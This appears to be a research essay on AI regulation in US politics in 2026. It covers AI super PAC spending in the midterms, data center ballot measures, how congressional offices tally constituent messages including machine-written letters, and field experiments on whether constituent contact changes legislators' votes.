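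The AI money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit in February (WYSU, 2026), and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections.

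Both networks support some rules, and they overlap on matters such as protecting children online, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. A victory for one network is therefore not always a defeat for regulation. Each network has a Democratic arm and a Republican arm, which makes it possible to compare the effect of a candidate's backers with that of the candidate's party.

### The primaries

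The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, and more than two-fifths of it went to a single race, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Voters who cared about AI safety could therefore choose either of the two leading candidates, so the result is poor evidence that opposing the AI industry hurts a candidate. The result also doesn't show that industry money wins elections, because the side that wanted stricter rules spent almost twice as much and lost. Axios' *AI money finds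 resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took Leading the Future's lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible for the result.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, criticized AI super PACs while campaigning for the state Senate and won in June. His win is a small counterexample to the fear of industry money. One state race can't show that his position helped, but it evidently did not prevent him from winning.

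Super PACs often avoided mentioning AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress who won the nomination. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). The network presumably did not expect its views on AI to win votes.

An observer interviewed for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) argued that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, since one junior representative would have little effect on federal policy. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against one supporter of AI rules might keep quiet about such rules, even if the money did not decide the race.

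Counts of victories are also misleading. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI super PACs got the primary outcome they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but many of those candidates were likely to win without help. The crypto network Fairshake reported 86 wins in 93 races across the whole election. White calculated that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

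### The general election

After the New York primary, the AI groups became more cautious. In July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the industry's influence on the midterms would probably grow. But by October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million available across its network. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

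Democrats then won both chambers. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But $64 million of crypto money went into one of those races, the Ohio Senate race won by the Democrat Sherrod Brown, so it would be wrong to describe the whole sum as a defeat for AI companies.

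The table covers prominent races in which AI groups took a side and excludes crypto money. Its figures come from Sataua and White. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. Its ad in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it for their own benefit.

| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center super PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
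| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) won |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) won |
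| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts beat an independent |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Florida 25th | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
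| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) won |

In all ten races between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat won, whichever AI group had helped. The sample is small, but party predicts these results much better than which AI group spent the money. Two Republicans with Public First's support lost, in Alabama and Florida, and the Florida seat went to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Republicans with Public First's support should have done better than other Republicans.

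Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but it backed candidates who lost, which makes that harder to believe. The claim fits South Carolina best, where Andrews attacked Graham over the industry's support for her and called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost by 4.4 points, so the attack could have decided the race if it moved just over 2% of voters, but nobody has shown that it did.

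### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in two cities approved ballot measures against data centers. Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions by about two to one in April (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 for a permanent ban in June (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

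*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 local measures on data centers in ten states in November. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all 47. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 measures, with that side winning all but one. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

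These data center votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they had legal or political consequences. But they took place where data centers were already controversial, and often because opponents had collected signatures. They also let people vote on data centers without changing parties, since a Republican could vote for a local ban and a Republican senator on the same day.

Candidates still saw an advantage in opposing data centers. Brown called the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in Ohio, where 71% of residents in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new construction. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wanted to temporarily halt their construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott even though he had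 already turned against new permits.

Opposition to data centers does not by itself show that voters support AI testing. Someone can oppose a data center because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills and have no opinion about the models that run inside it.

### Punishment of the industry, or a swing against Trump

Mansoor (2026) argues in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that voters fought back against technology companies by supporting candidates and ballot measures that would block data centers. Chow (2026) more modestly argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win.

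The simpler explanation is that voters were unhappy with the president and the economy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% approved of Trump's performance and 61% disapproved. Only 22% approved of the Democrats in Congress, so the party did not win because it was popular. CBS News (2026) found that most voters considered inflation a hardship and those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats.

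The September polls are also evidence against AI having a large separate effect on how people vote. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, Trump dismissed AI warnings and AI was heavily covered in the news, but the Democratic lead grew by only one point. Most of that lead predated the uproar over AI safety, but anger about data centers had been building for longer and could have contributed to it by early September.

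Exit polls are consistent with the data center explanation but do not show that the issue changed votes. Nationally, most people who opposed having a data center in their community voted for Democrats, and in Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local construction voted for Brown. But Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to favor limits on data centers, so the same pattern would appear even if the issue had not changed any votes. Brown also led among Ohio voters who rated the economy badly, and many of them probably also opposed local data centers.

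The two explanations also overlap. Lundry, drawing on three surveys of Election Day voters, concludes that this was an affordability election and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. Someone who voted against Husted over rising electricity bills was angry about both data centers and the cost of living, and may not have separated the two.

To measure how data centers affected votes, researchers would need to compare voters who chose the same party in 2024 and felt the same about Trump and the economy but disagreed about data centers. Surveys that interviewed the same people in both years would be best, since voters tend to misremember their past choices. The published CBS results compare one group at a time, so they can't isolate that effect. They are consistent with data centers having decided a few close races but give little reason to think AI decided control of Congress.

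## How congressional offices receive and count constituent messages

Few congressional offices can afford to poll their districts regularly. Between elections, they learn what constituents think about an AI bill mainly from messages, meetings, town halls, local news and interest groups. Noveck (2025), who advises New Jersey on AI, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That averages about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 legislators' offices, including requests for tours and for help with federal agencies.

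Nobody seems to have a firm count of the messages Congress receives. *How congressional offices process constituent communication* cites an older estimate of more than 200 million in 2004. The newer figure is less than half that, but volume has probably not fallen so far, so the two figures must count different things. Either is a lot for House offices, which can each employ at most 18 full-time staff.

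### From the inbox to the mail report

Suppose a constituent emails her representative in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran. The office first checks her address, because staff usually set aside messages from people who live outside the district. The office's correspondence software logs the email automatically.

When a constituent phones, someone has to type in the details, and some offices don't do it. For *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy gathered information from 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Of these, 95% recorded every letter and email, 79% recorded phone calls, 9% recorded Facebook messages and 6% recorded Twitter messages.

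A junior staffer or an intern then sorts the email. In Abernathy's survey, 89% of offices tagged messages by issue, but only 65% noted which side the constituent took. In the other offices, the email would count as a sign that a constituent cares about AI, with no record of whether she wants more regulation or less.

A legislative correspondent, a junior staffer who drafts letters to constituents, then looks for a reply on the subject that the office has already approved. If there is none, senior staff usually help write one and must approve it. Members themselves approve new replies in 42% of offices, but approve the reuse of old ones in only 28%, according to a study cited in *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. A representative may therefore be more likely to see the first email about an unfamiliar AI bill than later ones that can be answered with an existing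 reply.

Most offices also summarize their mail in a report for other staff, usually once a week. Abernathy found that 34% of offices listed every issue in these reports, 49% listed only the top issues and 17% listed none. The top issues are commonly the first three or five, so AI could be the sixth most common subject every week and never appear. Only nine offices said their reports gave the numbers for and against. About a quarter of offices quoted constituents' own words, for instance when a message was unusual or represented a large batch.

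Offices can still look up the balance of opinion when they need it. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) interviewed 18 senior staffers, who said they often included the tally on a bill when advising the member how to vote. They also described weekly meetings at which staff told the member which issues constituents had raised most. An office thus reviews the most frequently raised issues regularly, but may count supporters and opponents only when a vote approaches, and most AI bills never reach that stage.

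LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* describes a survey in which staff in 26 offices were more pessimistic, saying that the contents of messages rarely influenced policy. They used messages to track rough sentiment and sent replies. The junior staff who log the mail called much of it misinformed, too late or unrelated to anything the member was working on. The accounts may differ because senior staff were describing prominent bills, while junior staff see the mail on everything else.

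### Who writes

For *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) surveyed 1,001 adults between August and October 2025. About 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year, but because people exaggerate their civic activity, Neblo puts the true share at about one in seven. College graduates were more likely to have contacted their member. Over 40% of those who had not done so believed that members didn't care about their concerns, so a lack of contact is poor evidence that constituents are satisfied.

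In the same survey, 25% of Democrats, 19% of Republicans and 18% of independents reported contacting their member. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance. Party affects whom people contact more than whether they do. David Broockman and Timothy Ryan found in *Preaching to the Choir* (2016) that Americans are more likely to contact legislators of their own party. A Republican representative will therefore tend to hear from constituents who are more Republican than the district as a whole, and Republican voters usually support AI regulation somewhat less than Democrats do.

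A tally can also show the wrong majority when one side is much more motivated to write. Suppose a district has 600,000 adults, of whom 360,000 favor AI testing, 120,000 oppose it and the rest have no view. One in 2,000 supporters writes to the representative, compared with one in 400 opponents, perhaps because a local employer has asked its workers to write. The office receives 180 letters in favor and 300 against, a ratio of five to three against testing, although supporters in the district outnumber opponents three to one.

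Although it is a mistake to treat that tally as a poll, it correctly suggests that opponents care more, which a legislator worried about reelection may reasonably want to know.

### How far politicians and staff misjudge their constituents

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by Broockman and Christopher Skovron, reported surveys of 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014. On nine issues, politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made larger errors. This may have been partly because conservatives contacted politicians more often at the time. Neblo's 2025 figures don't show conservatives making more contact, so this source of error may have weakened or even reversed.

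Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found similar mistakes in Congress. In August 2016 they surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides from 91 offices. They asked the aides to guess what percentage of people in their district or state would support each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. On background checks for gun buyers, 91% of the aides guessed too low.

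Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that aides to Republicans overestimated support for the conservative position by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the policy. Aides to Democrats overestimated it by an average of 5 to 11 points on four policies. On repeal of the Affordable Care Act, they instead overestimated support for the law by an average of 24 points.

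Aides who expected a close race were generally no more accurate about constituents' opinions than those working for members in safe seats, and long experience in Congress made no difference either. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups also made larger errors, though the survey can't show that the groups caused the errors.

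Fewer than one in ten of the invited aides took part. The choice of policies may also have exaggerated the conservative lean. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, so an aide who was guessing had far more room to guess too low than too high. On repeal of the health care law, where opinion was more evenly divided, each party's aides overestimated support for their own party's position.

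Neither study asked about AI. But large majorities in both parties support AI testing, as they do background checks, so uninformed guesses about that support would probably also be too low. Aides who dislike regulation, or who hear about AI mostly from companies, might underestimate it the most.

### What staff say about letters, calls and visits

Much of the usual advice on contacting Congress comes from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with both congressional offices and advocacy groups. It asks congressional staff how much influence different kinds of contact would have on an undecided legislator. In-person visits from constituents always rank highest. The share of staff who thought these visits would have "some" or "a lot" of influence was 99% in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015 (Congressional Management Foundation, 2017).

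A chart shown by NADO (2014), an association of regional development organizations, compares visits with other kinds of contact:

| Contact with the Washington office | Staff who expected some or a lot of influence % |
|---|---|
| In-person visits from constituents | 97 |
| Individual postal letters | 90 |
| Individual emails | 88 |
| Phone calls | 86 |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82 |
| Form postal letters | 54 |
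| Form emails | 51 |
| Comments on social media | 42 |

Combining the survey answers "some influence" and "a lot of influence" hides large differences. Only 7% of staff expected a lobbyist's visit to have a lot of influence, while 54% expected a constituent's visit to, according to Congressional Management Foundation slides. In an older survey, 44% expected individualized postal letters to have a lot of influence, compared with 3% for identical letters (Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*). Half of the staff in that survey believed groups sent identical messages without constituents' knowledge or consent.

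These statements are about a hypothetical undecided legislator, and congressional aides have an obvious reason to claim that voters have more influence than lobbyists. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including two experiments in their survey.

In the first, the aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. The number of letters, their wording and the type of sender varied at random, so the aides could not easily tell which feature was being tested. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised aides' likelihood of mentioning them to the member by 0.92 points on a four-point scale. Going from 20 to 200 added only 0.44 points and did not clearly increase the letters' weight in the aides' advice. When the letters were worded similarly, aides were less likely to mention them and gave them less weight. Aides also thought that letters from employees of a large local company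 represented the district better than letters from ordinary constituents did.

The second experiment let aides admit something embarrassing without being identified. Each aide counted how many items on a list had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. Half saw four items, such as talking to a business representative, and the other half saw the same four plus talking to a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The average count was 2.84 items for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45% of aides would include the extra item in their count.

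That estimate is based on so few aides that the true share could be close to zero. Aides may also have learned something from a donor for reasons unrelated to the donation. The experiment with imaginary letters is better evidence, though it still measured only what aides expected to do. Researchers have used separate field experiments to test whether real messages change votes.

### Scripts and petitions on AI

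Many messages about AI use wording supplied by an organization. 5 Calls, a nonprofit, gives people phone numbers for their legislators and a script to read. In autumn 2026 it listed AI regulation near the top of its 52 issues and had a separate page for the AI Kill Switch Act. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* lists six requests, from which callers choose one to three. The requests include support for the Kill Switch Act, support for a bill to ban superintelligent AI, limits on data centers' use of land, water and energy, and a congressional committee on AI. The page tells callers who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office will tally the call. It gives no count of the calls.

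Six possible requests are awkward for an intern to log. The intern may give a call from someone who wants a committee and cheaper electricity the same "AI regulation" tag as a call from someone who wants to stop superintelligence. The office would then know that calls about AI had increased, but have little idea which bill would satisfy the callers.

Resistbot, which turns text messages into letters to officials, does publish a count of petition signers. A user named Kelly created the petition *Push for congressional regulation of AI* on September 30, 2026, and it had 686 signers in October. Its text is nearly the same as the 5 Calls script. If each signer's letter went to one representative and two senators, the average House office received fewer than two copies and the average Senate office about 14. Anyone can pay about $10 to promote a petition to 160 people.

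Congressional staff are likely to discount identical letters. Staff estimate that form emails make up at least two-thirds of incoming messages. In survey results relayed by Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personalized emails would be enough to get their office's attention. Only 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails would be enough to make their office consider the requested action.

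The two services also promote causes such as abolishing the immigration agency ICE and impeaching the defense secretary, so most of their users are probably on the left. A Republican office that gets a burst of calls about AI that follow a 5 Calls script might conclude that AI regulation is a Democratic cause, though most Republican voters also want it, according to polls.

### Machine-written letters

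Staff value personal letters partly because they take effort to write. AI removes most of that effort, so an organization that once sent 500 copies of one email can now make each one different.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would answer AI-written mail. In 2020 they had students write letters for and against policies on guns, abortion, policing, taxes, health and education. They gave these letters to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

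Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Causes. Reply rates were almost identical on guns and health. Machine-written emails had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though chance could explain the difference. Their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, abortion and taxes.

Some of GPT-3's letters contained mistakes, and at least one legislator noticed that "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models would rarely make such mistakes, so the small gap in reply rates between AI-written and human-written letters has probably closed.

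However, a reply is weak evidence that an office was fooled. Staff may answer a suspicious email to be safe, and more than four in five emails of either kind got no answer, which doesn't show whether staff believed them. Kreps and Kriner also didn't measure whether the emails entered a tally or changed anyone's view of public opinion. And congressional offices may check addresses more carefully than state legislators, many of whom have few staff.

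Kreps and Kriner mention detection software that is right nearly 90% of the time, but this is less useful than it sounds. If 100 of every 1,000 emails are machine-written, such software would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the flagged emails would be genuine.

Congressional offices need to know whether a real person in the district chose to send a message, and even perfect detection of AI-written text would not show that. A constituent who asks a chatbot to help her write about AI safety still has an opinion. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* summarizes a study of 84 cases in which AI-written submissions overwhelmed courts and other public services. In nearly nine out of ten of those cases, a person had sent the text. Checking addresses helps catch invented people, but not a sender who has a list of real names and addresses.

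### What offices have done since

The House has put more visible effort into using AI to handle mail than into detecting AI-written mail. It adopted an AI policy in September 2024. By December 17, 2025, 150 members' offices had licenses for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and every office was due to get access in January 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026).

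In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ward (2025), who directs the House's digital service, testified that advocacy groups already used AI to target Congress and that offices used it to draft form letters. Each office still analyzed trends in its mail by hand. Ward wants the House to store constituent data centrally, with each member controlling access, so that new software can sort messages and measure sentiment. An aide considering whether the member should cosponsor a bill might then see immediately that 500 constituents had written about it. Ward's testimony does not propose a way to tell whether those constituents wrote their own letters.

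Privacy rules currently limit what offices can automate. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that staff were still not supposed to put constituent data into AI, though he used a chatbot for much of his other work. Keeping Pace, a newsletter for congressional staff, reported in 2026 that neither chamber had formally approved AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks unsupervised, but that lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using them for constituent outreach.

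AI could improve how offices reply to constituents. In an experiment by Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), 120 people acted as legislative staffers answering constituents' emails, and those who received complete AI drafts worked faster than those who received sentence-by-sentence suggestions. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch found that personalized AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*. But in Neblo's survey, only 21% thought a chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to engage.

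Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to rely less on the volume of mail and more on district polls and town meetings. Polls would probably give more weight to supporters of AI rules, who are a large majority but seldom write to Congress. Town meetings would favor people with the time and motivation to attend, who on AI may be those fighting a local data center.

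## Whether constituent contact changes votes

In two field experiments on fairly low-profile bills, a few emails or phone calls from constituents changed how some state legislators voted. No experiment appears to have tested whether constituent contact changes votes in Congress, so the evidence there comes mainly from past campaigns, in which the effect of contact is hard to separate from other influences.

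### Why a successful campaign is weak evidence

Smith (2015), a former Missouri state senator, found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that bills in the state passed more often when more constituents wrote in to support them, though the messages may not have caused the votes. Campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on what passed.

Advocacy groups aim their campaigns at legislators who might be persuaded. Suppose a group asks its supporters to call ten senators who are leaning toward a bill, but not ten who are firmly against it, and the calls change no votes. If eight of the first ten and one of the second ten vote yes, support is still 70 percentage points higher among the senators who got calls, because the group chose senators who already leaned toward the bill.

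News can also produce a misleading correlation between contact and votes. After a serious AI accident, constituents would call their legislators, but legislators would also read about the accident and change their minds regardless of the calls. And people tend to contact legislators of their own party, so many messages reach someone who already agrees.

Legislators often vote as their constituents wish without any pressure. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with opinion in their districts. The legislators sided with the district's majority 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained most of the votes, and legislators in competitive districts were not reliably more likely to side with the majority. Constituents may get the votes they want mainly by electing legislators who agree with them.

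A randomized field experiment avoids these problems because researchers randomly choose which legislators get messages during a real campaign. If those legislators' votes then differ from the others' by more than chance would explain, the messages are the likely cause.

### Emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published an early experiment of this kind in 2009. He worked with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups. The coalition's software directed supporters' emails to only one group. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) reports a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator* puts the increase in support at about 20 percentage points.

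The legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing your representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the main experiments. But a New Hampshire state representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails amount to one for every thousand people. A member of the US House represents roughly 760,000 people and would have to receive about 760 emails to match that rate.

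The 20-point estimate is very uncertain. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them supported the bills, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. An experiment this small can detect only a very large effect, so when it does detect one, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Phone calls in Michigan

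The larger experiment included all 148 members of Michigan's legislature. In 2011 a coalition was campaigning for a bill that would require every public school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, grouped legislators by party, chamber, past votes and type of district. Within each group, they randomly assigned legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

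A consulting firm recruited the callers by phoning people in the chosen districts, reading them a short account of a Michigan student who had killed himself after an assault, and offering to connect them to their legislator at no charge. The firm put those who accepted directly through to the legislator's office, and they asked for a yes vote. The callers were constituents, but most probably would not have called on their own.

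In one experiment, legislators whom researchers had picked to receive calls from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) suggests that even a handful of calls is informative because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most bills.

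This estimate is also rough. If the four groups were equal in size and about four in five legislators would have backed the bill anyway, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of around 15 points, more than the effect itself. Grouping similar legislators beforehand and accounting for their voting records narrow that margin. The result was statistically significant, but an effect of only a few points would also fit the data.

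Bergan and Cole tested whether the calls' effect varied with ten characteristics of legislators, such as party, gender and the closeness of their last election. Only party seemed to make a difference. Ten such tests would produce at least one false difference about 40% of the time, and the party difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for this. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently to calls.

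The bill was better known than a typical state bill. The state senate had passed an earlier version with exemptions that drew criticism in the press, and some Republicans saw the measure as a way to promote gay rights. But the parties had no settled positions on it, and Bergan expects contact to have less effect on more publicized and polarizing issues. In 2024, AI testing was probably more like this bill. It had much more publicity after September 2026, though officials in both parties were still divided.

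### Poll results in New Mexico

Legislators might also respond to public opinion if someone told them what it was. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in summer 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

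The 70-member House of Representatives passed the rebate by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart. With so few votes to compare, researchers can learn little beyond the basic result. An earlier reanalysis had gone further, concluding that legislators passed the information on to like-minded colleagues, which would have nearly doubled its total effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) corrected that reanalysis, in which a coding error had caused the software to treat all legislators as equally like-minded.

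After the correction, the best estimate was that receiving the results made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the rebate, with a plausible range from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely. The evidence that the information had spread was too weak to support a conclusion. This does not overturn Butler and Nickerson's finding, because Coppock was trying to estimate more than they had from the same votes. But an effect of 25 points on 35 legislators is about nine votes, too few to change the outcome, since the rebate passed by a margin of 35.

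### Experiments that found no effect

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Lobbying did not increase support for a bill in any of them. In the first, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed legislators in person about bills to help veterans. In the others, lobbyists for colleges sent around 200 legislators information about funding for higher education and asked them to post their support on Twitter.

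The advocate's briefings lowered the share of legislators who cosponsored a bill by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 2.1 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 3. In two of the email experiments, the estimates were −1.4 and −0.9 points. In the last email experiment, nobody in either group posted anything.

In the first experiment, a legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was persuasive when it came from the staffer, which seems too confident. Cosponsorship was about 10 points higher among the staffer's legislators, but by chance the staffer had briefed more of them on two bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this, they estimated an effect of 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. Their better evidence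 is an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

These results provide little direct evidence about constituent contact. The lobbyists supplied facts about policy, and no constituents took part. The outcomes were cosponsorship and tweets, which legislators can skip, rather than roll-call votes, which require them to choose. In two of the email experiments, the comparison group also received a request to tweet, so those experiments measured only the effect of adding a one-page research report to the request.

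Two experiments by Kalla and Porter (2020), reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, are a more serious challenge to the New Mexico result. They repeatedly invited 2,346 state legislators to a website showing estimates of opinion in their own districts. In the first experiment 11% looked at it, and in the second 2.3% did. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents wanted.

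In the first experiment, the website covered eight prominent issues, including abortion, gun background checks and the minimum wage. About 260 legislators opened it, and roughly a fifth of them answered a follow-up survey. Their guesses about district opinion were off by about 18 points on average, whether or not they had seen the district's figures. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 6 points, but not a smaller one.

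| Experiment | Legislators | What some of them received | What researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 120 | About three constituent emails | Votes on smoke-free workplaces | +20 points |
| Michigan | 148 | 22 to 65 constituent calls | Final vote on an anti-bullying bill | +12 points |
| New Mexico | 70 | Poll results for their district | Vote on a tax rebate | Much closer match with district opinion |
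| Camp and colleagues, first | 81 | A volunteer advocate's briefing | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points |
| Camp and colleagues, other three | 196 to 210 | Lobbyists' emailed information | Supportive tweets | −1.4 to 0 points |
| Kalla and Porter | 2,346 | Access to estimates of district opinion | Accuracy about constituents | No detectable improvement |

### What could explain the different results

The experiments that changed votes concerned bills on which most legislators had no reputation to protect. A representative who had never taken a position on a tax rebate could follow a district poll without appearing inconsistent. The same representative has probably campaigned on a position on abortion and expects to keep it whatever a website shows. *Want to influence votes in the NH House*, by the New Hampshire nonprofit Citizens Count, compared people's online submissions about bills with how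 committees voted. It found that submissions might matter on little-known or less partisan bills but seemed to have no effect, or possibly a negative one, on most others.

How and when legislators received the information probably mattered too. In Michigan, constituents phoned legislators during the two-week campaign, and in New Mexico, legislators received results about proposals they were about to vote on. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website to read about issues that might not come up that year. Advocates who want a member of Congress to know that the district favors AI testing would do better to give the member the polling figure just before a markup than to publish it online.

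A call from a constituent also shows the legislator that at least one voter cares enough to pick up the phone, which a lobbyist's research report does not. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 field experiment by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents increased their support.

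Legislators seem to learn much more from whether constituents call than from how many do. In Michigan, the effect was slightly weaker in the group with 65 calls than in the others, though this could be due to chance. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators and found that message volume had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to obscure ones. It attributes this to email, which has made extra messages so easy to send that legislators no longer treat volume as a sign of concern and instead rely on whether they trust the source.

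Publication bias may also explain the two successes on constituent contact. Small experiments that find a large effect are more likely to reach a journal than small experiments that find nothing, so these two may overstate how well contact usually works. They also cover only two bills in two states, which are not many to generalize from.

### Experiments involving Congress

Experiments on Congress have measured things other than votes. 50CAN describes one in which 69 House schedulers and senior staffers drew up a mock schedule for their representative. They favored requests from constituents and gave no clear preference to people connected with campaign donors. In a later field experiment, an organization asked 191 congressional offices for real meetings, and donors got better access. The two results are a good reason to give more weight to what offices do than to what their staff do in an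 exercise.

J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA* found that Democrats were more willing to recruit others to email Congress about climate change when they expected to influence people who leaned Democratic. If supporters of AI rules behave the same way, their campaigns will produce many messages to Democratic offices and few to Republican ones, where messages might change more votes.

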